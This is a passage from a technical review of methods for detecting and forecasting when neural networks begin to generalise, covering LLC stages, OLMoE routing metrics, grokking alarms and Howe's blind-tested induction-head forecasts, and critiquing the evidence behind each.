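In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) in small transformers, including a two-layer language model and a network that learned to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt. They used the LLC curves to divide training into stages, then compared these stages with changes in the networks' behaviour and internal structure, such as the formation of induction heads in the language model.

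The stage boundaries coincided with changes in what the networks could do, which is good evidence that the LLC responds to real developments in a language model as well as in arithmetic networks. It is weaker evidence that the LLC can give early warning, because the boundaries come from the shape of the finished curve, and plateaus and peaks are easier to identify after the curve has passed them. The LLC needs no held-out data, but each estimate requires many sampling steps around a checkpoint.

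### How texts travel through OLMoE

The main attempt to track generalisation inside a large model is Li and colleagues' study of OLMoE. They found that the pretraining loss did not track benchmark scores, then examined the routing pathways (the sequences of experts that texts pass through) of pretraining texts that met their definition of memorised.

At each layer, a router gives every expert a weight for each token. Li and colleagues average these weights over a text, rank the experts and keep the top ones until their weights add up to 0.7. The experts kept at each layer, in order, form the text's pathway. Pathway distance is the edit distance between two pathways, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If two pathways differ only in one layer, where one uses experts 3, 1 and 5 and the other uses 3, 1 and 7, the distance is 1.

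The average distance between texts from the same domain started low, rose while the model was memorising them and then fell. Li and colleagues interpret the fall as the model learning to process related texts in the same way. The fall was steepest in the early layers, while the distance in the final layer increased. The distance between maths texts and code did not fall steadily, so the change was not simply due to all texts coming to use the same experts. How evenly the model spread its work over the experts also explained only about 6% of the variation in distance. But because the distance was also low at the start, a low value alone doesn't show whether a model has learned shared methods or has barely begun training.

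Pathway consistency describes how smoothly a single text moves from layer to layer. The router stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each expert. Li and colleagues average these vectors at every layer, weighted by how much the text uses each expert, and compare neighbouring layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Their formula is

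C = 1 − average of (similarity between neighbouring layers / highest such similarity).

With this formula, a higher C means more erratic routing, as they explain. They report that C rises with benchmark accuracy, which would mean that routing becomes more erratic as the model improves, yet they conclude that it becomes smoother. The most likely explanation is that they calculated the correlations without the "1 −" in the published formula.

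### Correlations from a handful of checkpoints

Li and colleagues then compared both metrics with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints:

| Correlation with benchmark accuracy | Maths | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

Validation loss is the loss on outside texts from the same domain. To be useful, it should have a strong negative correlation with accuracy, but in maths and code the correlation was positive. The routing metrics appear to track accuracy far better in every domain.

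However, the study has only ten checkpoints, and its correlations exclude those from before accuracy began its sustained rise. The published rank correlations, which compare only the order of the values, suggest that few checkpoints remained. In maths and chemistry, the rank correlation for consistency is 0.9487, exactly what four checkpoints would give if the two orderings agreed except for one tie. The values for common sense and code similarly match five and six checkpoints, respectively. With four checkpoints, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual 5% significance test.

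Any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated. If accuracy at four successive checkpoints is 20%, 30%, 35% and 38%, its correlation with the checkpoint numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 0.97, so counting checkpoints would track accuracy about as well as the routing metrics do. To show that routing adds information, a study would have to compare models that have trained for equally long but differ in accuracy, or show that unusually large changes in routing accompany unusually large gains in accuracy.

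The metrics and accuracy also come from the same checkpoints, so the correlations don't show whether the metrics can predict later accuracy. The metrics could help a developer estimate current accuracy without running benchmarks, which is the main use Li and colleagues propose. A forecast would have to relate routing at one checkpoint to accuracy at a later one, and include the period before accuracy starts to rise.

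Even to monitor a live run, the method needs some changes. The routing calculations require no labels or held-out data, but selecting the memorised texts requires their losses at the final checkpoint, which doesn't exist until training ends. The metrics also apply only to mixture-of-experts models, though Li and colleagues suggest constructing "virtual pathways" for other architectures in future work.

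A mathematical bound on the error of a one-layer mixture-of-experts model supports the metrics by showing that simpler routing allows better generalisation. The proof and the small experiment linking pathway distance to the bound both assume that the router stays fixed while the experts learn. In OLMoE, the router was changing too, and its weights settled faster than those of the experts. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect simpler routing to help, but it doesn't describe how routing changes during pretraining or when accuracy should improve.

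The main candidates differ most in the size of the networks on which researchers have tried them and in whether they have any measured lead time:

| Measurement | Data needed | Largest network tested | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss oscillations | Training loss | Two-layer transformer, about 400,000 parameters | Measured by step 400, for success or failure by step 10,000; no date |
| Commutator defect | Training batches | Encoder–decoder transformer, about 1.5 million parameters | 200 to 112,000 steps before sustained 98% test accuracy; one missed onset |
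| ILDR | Labelled held-out examples | Small transformers with up to four layers | 950 steps on average over eight seeds, before 95% test accuracy; zero or negative with more data |
| Distributional spectral signal | A chosen quantity recorded during training | Small transformer on modular addition | Rises around the transition |
| Compressed size | Weights and a limit on the loss | Small networks on arithmetic tasks | Falls as the network generalises |
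| LLC | Training examples | Two-layer language model | Changes coincide with new behaviour |
| OLMoE routing metrics | Pretraining texts, selected using the final checkpoint | 7 billion parameters | None measured; compared with accuracy at the same checkpoint |

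## Do these measurements hold up as forecasts?

A measurement can track generalisation very closely and still be useless for forecasting it. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and tracked the effective rank of their weight matrices, which is roughly the number of directions in which a matrix acts strongly. In the 29 networks that grokked, test accuracy reached 95% between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The timing of the steepest fall in one matrix's effective rank had a correlation of 0.99 with this onset across seeds, but the fall came about 900 steps later. In 28 of the 29 networks, it didn't begin until test accuracy had passed 10%, so testing the network directly would have revealed the change sooner.

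A forecast has to come before the event, and it has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong.

### An earlier lesson from finished networks

Researchers had already met a similar problem with measures meant to show, without a test set, how well a trained network generalises. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested 40 such measures on more than 10,000 image-recognition networks. In the main experiment, they varied seven training settings, each with three values, and trained every network until its training loss was about 0.01. They scored each measure by its rank correlation with the gap between a network's error on new images and its error on training images. The correlation is 1 if the measure ranks the networks in exactly the same order as the gap does, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is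 the reverse of the other.

The best measure, a version of sharpness, scored 0.48, which means it ordered about three-quarters of all pairs of networks correctly. A measure based on how far each layer can stretch its input scored −0.54, so networks that were more complex by this measure tended to generalise better.

However, an overall score can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that depended only on a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in just one setting. One sharpness measure with an overall score of 0.40 scored 0.72 when only the learning rate varied, but −0.36 when only the amount of dropout varied. On the same networks, the rule of thumb that more dropout helps, which uses no information from inside them, scored 0.97.

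Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues made the test stricter in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They changed one setting at a time, trained ten networks before and ten after each change, and checked whether a measure predicted which group would generalise better. Each of the 24 measures got the direction wrong for every combination of seeds in at least one of these changes. One of the better measures worked when they increased the depth from three to four but failed completely from four to five.

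A measure's worst case matters because its average accuracy is little help to a developer who has made one particular change. If a measure is always right for 95 changes and always wrong for five others, its average accuracy is 95%, but it will always mislead a developer who makes one of those five. Judging a measure by its worst case is still harsh, because almost any measure will fail somewhere if researchers try enough changes, and Dziugaite and colleagues did find measures that worked for most of the changes they tried.

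Newer comparisons have found similar weaknesses. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a standard image network on pictures of clothes and tracked its path norm, which had done fairly well as a measure in the 2019 comparison. After the network had fitted its training images, the path norm slowly fell under one common optimiser and rose under another, although test error was similar. Whether a rising path norm triggered an alarm would therefore have depended on the optimiser. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, repeated the 2019 comparison with corrupted test images and found that measures that worked well on clean images did not reliably work well on corrupted ones. Most of this work concerns how well finished networks generalise, not when a transition will happen, but a forecast of onset could fail in the same way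 whenever the training recipe changes.

### What a forecast has to report

Howe proposes rules for scoring forecasts of onset. Onset must be defined in advance as the first time a test score passes a fixed threshold. Howe had previously used half of each run's highest score as the threshold, but nobody knows that value until the run has ended, and a single outlier can distort it. The rules also allow only one alarm per run.

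Lead times mean little without a count of false alarms. A rule that always raised the alarm at step 100 would have a long lead time in every network that eventually generalised. Mehendale and Chopra found a measurement that behaved almost like this. They tracked how closely the units of a small network without attention resembled single waves, and counted a warning when this measure rose well above its average over an initial baseline period. The warning came before the onset on all 15 seeds, but nearly always at the first measurement after the baseline ended, so the lead time depended on the length of the baseline. Lengthening the baseline from 2,500 to 10,000 steps cut the median lead from 10,000 steps to 2,500. The warning also appeared in all five networks trained on random answers, which left nothing to generalise. Among their transformers, a similar warning appeared in all seven runs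 that never grokked.

Thresholds also need testing on runs that researchers did not use to choose them. Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measurement, baseline and threshold on the network without attention. Only one, based on the size of the gradient, gave an early warning on every seed and no false alarms. When they shortened its baseline from 5,000 to 2,500 steps, it gave false alarms in all five random-answer networks. They treat the one success as exploratory.

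*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* reported lead times together with false alarms two months before Howe, so Howe's claim that earlier work never scored warning signals as forecasts isn't quite right. Its signal comes from the probabilities that a transformer gives to the correct answers for 100 training examples, and it rises when those probabilities stop following their recent pattern of change. With a fixed threshold and new seeds, the alarm came before the onset in four of the five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also came in six of the 12 runs that never grokked. On another set of seeds, the same threshold produced no correct or false alarms.

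The paper's main score for this signal is 0.93, the chance that a grokking run ranks above a non-grokking one. But at a stricter threshold, the method caught two of the five grokking runs and gave false alarms on three of the 12 non-grokking runs. A signal with those results can't score above 0.85. The 0.93 was probably calculated using data from after the onset as well, which helps to classify finished runs but not to forecast grokking.

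A forecast should also give a range of dates, and researchers should check how often the event falls inside it. Howe's last requirement is a blind test, in which researchers fix and publish the whole rule before anyone starts the new runs. Ideally, those runs should use settings that were not used to tune the rule.

### Alarms that failed when training changed

Howe first applied these rules to 466 existing runs. The networks were either transformers learning modular arithmetic or networks without attention learning to recognise handwritten digits, with large initial weights as in Omnigrok. In many runs, Howe had altered the training, either by holding the weight norm at a chosen level or by rewarding the network for representing related examples in similar ways. A companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), reports that a reward based on a + b equalling b + a made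 networks grok 2.7 times sooner, or 17 times sooner when combined with control of the norm. Across the 466 runs, the changes to training moved the onset by a factor of up to about 100.

Forecasting worked well on ordinary runs. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, or 60% of the delay, and raised no false alarms in runs that had settled on the wrong solution.

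Howe then tuned alarms on ordinary digit-recognition runs and tested them on altered ones. The median lead of an alarm based on the weight norm dropped to zero, because the altered runs could generalise at norms where ordinary runs never did. The combined forecaster also failed, because it relied on the norm to avoid false alarms. A simpler probe of what the network represented still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms when some of the failed runs resembled successful ones. An alarm well tuned to one training recipe may therefore fail when the recipe changes, which is probably when a developer most needs it.

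The most successful repair combined this probe with a range of norms at which earlier experiments had shown generalisation was possible. It gave a median lead of 12,400 steps on the altered runs and missed no onsets. Howe concludes that knowledge of the mechanism transfers to new conditions better than fitted thresholds, which did not transfer between arithmetic and digit recognition in either direction. This is plausible, but it rests on one successful design for one well-studied mechanism.

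No forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5% on arithmetic. Some networks trained on arithmetic had formed the right internal structure but never generalised, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before starting to generalise.

A spectral probe that needed no labels looked especially promising in its first validation, with a lead of 34,200 steps. It then failed a second test, for which Howe had fixed the criteria in advance. It gave false alarms in new runs that had settled on the wrong solution, and it mainly detected whether the training had been altered. The alterations also changed when networks generalised, so a probe that detected them could easily appear to predict the onset.

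### Thirty networks that learned to copy

The strongest evidence that forecasting can work concerns induction heads. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings but different seeds. They learned an artificial language in which the current token determined which tokens were likely to come next, and passages recurred at varying distances. The event to be forecast was the point at which repetition lowered a network's loss by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the network. A formula based on the training settings, like the one that Aoyama and colleagues fitted, would predict the same step for all 30 networks.

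The alarm came from the previous-token head, the earlier circuit that supplies induction heads with information. Howe compared it with two signals that don't require looking inside the network:

| Signal | Rank correlation with the onset | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 |
| Early, gradual improvement in copying | −0.03 | Not reported |

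Training loss had an advantage here, because its threshold was chosen with knowledge of the results. It ranked the networks as well as the circuit did, but only by detecting the change as it happened. In at least one network, it crossed the threshold 25 steps too late. Howe had planned to judge the signals by rank correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake.

Howe forecast each onset by adding 975 steps to the time of the alarm. The errors on the first 15 seeds gave a margin of about 150 steps either way for 90% coverage. The other 15 onsets all fell within that margin of their forecasts. The forecast narrowed the range from 1,750 steps, the spread of all 30 onsets, to about 300. This result is encouraging, but a method with a true coverage of only 82% would also get all 15 right about one time in 20.

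Howe then fixed the rule and tested it blind on two new set-ups:

| Test | Change from the original networks | Onsets inside the window | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining seeds (not blind) | None | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | Another language of the same kind | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

### When the circuit forms for another reason

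For the first set of false-alarm tests, Howe trained ten networks on text without any repetition, where copying doesn't help, and five networks with only one layer, which can't form the circuit for copying. The alarm didn't go off in any of the 15. These tests were easier than they look, because Howe had predicted that the previous-token head would form in the ten networks trained without repetition and cause false alarms. It never formed, because it had no use in such a simple language.

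For a harder test, Howe built a language in which the previous-token head was useful for something besides copying, because the next token also depended partly on the token before the current one. The head formed in ten networks that could not learn to copy, and the alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400. The head is necessary for copying, but networks can also form it for other purposes.

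Early improvement in copying was also unreliable on its own, causing brief false alarms in two of ten runs. But when Howe required both signals at the same test, none of the ten blocked networks produced a false alarm. In ten networks that could learn to copy, the combined alarms came in exactly the same order as the onsets, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

This is a good result, but it changes what the alarm detects. In the trap language, the head forms early because it helps with the basic task, so the combined alarm presumably goes off only at the first signs of copying. It would then be a less independent warning, because it would depend on the ability itself starting to appear. In the simpler language, those early signs carried no information about timing, so we can't assume that either signal will be informative in a new setting.

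Across all its tests, the combined alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked networks. Howe describes this as certified, but zero out of 33 is consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

### From a fixed delay to a ratio

The rule of adding 975 steps worked in both blind tests because neither changed the pace of training much. The gap between alarm and onset became 2.27 times longer when Howe halved the learning rate, and 2.35 times longer with half the batch size. Either change would stretch a gap of 975 steps to more than 2,200, far outside the window.

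Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm tended to come at the same fraction of the way to the onset. The median was 84%, and all 80 runs lay between 74% and 90%, although their onset times varied threefold. The final rule therefore multiplies the alarm step instead of adding to it:

1.11 × alarm step ≤ onset ≤ 1.36 × alarm step.

If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the earliest onset is step 5,000 × 1.11 = 5,550 and the latest is step 5,000 × 1.36 = 6,800. Using the median multiplier of 1.19, the most likely onset is about step 5,950. The alarm therefore comes 550 to 1,800 steps before onset.

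Howe found the ratio by examining finished runs, so it had to be tested on new ones. With the window fixed in advance, all five onsets at an untried learning rate fell inside it, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, and no blocked network triggered an alarm. Five runs are weak evidence of how often the window will contain the onset, since a rule that was right only 55% of the time would get all five right about one time in 20.

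The ratio is also much less precise than the earlier rule. An alarm at step 5,500, roughly typical of the original 30 networks, gives a forecast window from about 6,100 to 7,480. Those 30 onsets all fell between 5,650 and 7,400, so someone who already knew the results for these settings would gain little from the forecast. It is more useful for new settings with no earlier results to consult. Nobody knows why the fraction is about 84%. Howe hypothesises that different patterns in the data compete to shape the weights.

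### What a laboratory with one large run would lack

Howe's study is a preprint by a single author. Its forecasts concern two-layer networks, artificial languages and one ability with an already known precursor. The dated plans and predictions are in a public code repository, and the paper lists the predictions that failed. This makes the results more credible than those of an unplanned search for signals, although no outside body held the plans. The public checkpoints that Howe also examined are too far apart to test a forecast for an individual run.

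To apply the method to a large language model, developers would first need to know which circuit to watch. Researchers have studied induction heads for years, but they have no comparable precursor for most of the abilities that developers worry about. Finding one takes detailed study of the network's internals, and the trap language shows that developers would also need to know what else the circuit could be used for.

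A laboratory that trains one large model also has no group of similar runs from which to measure the window. The range from 1.11 to 1.36 came from 80 runs of small networks, and Howe advises developers to measure their own. They could do this on smaller models, but that would assume that the ratio stays the same as models grow. The only change of size in the blind tests was an increase in width from 256 to 320. Developers would also need to check the window again after any change to the training recipe that could alter the pace of learning, and a single long run may include several such changes.

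A laboratory would also lack runs in which the ability can't appear, and without them it can't measure false alarms. Howe thinks building a library of such runs is the most practical step developers could take. Removing repetition from the text or a layer from the network was enough to prevent copying. But to prevent an ability such as finding security flaws in software, a developer would have to work out which training data produce it, and removing those data might weaken many other abilities too.

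Even a fairly low false-alarm rate could become a problem if a developer monitored many abilities at once. Howe's rules allow a rate of up to 5%. At that rate, a laboratory watching for 20 abilities that were never going to appear would get at least one false alarm about 64% of the time, if the alarms were independent.
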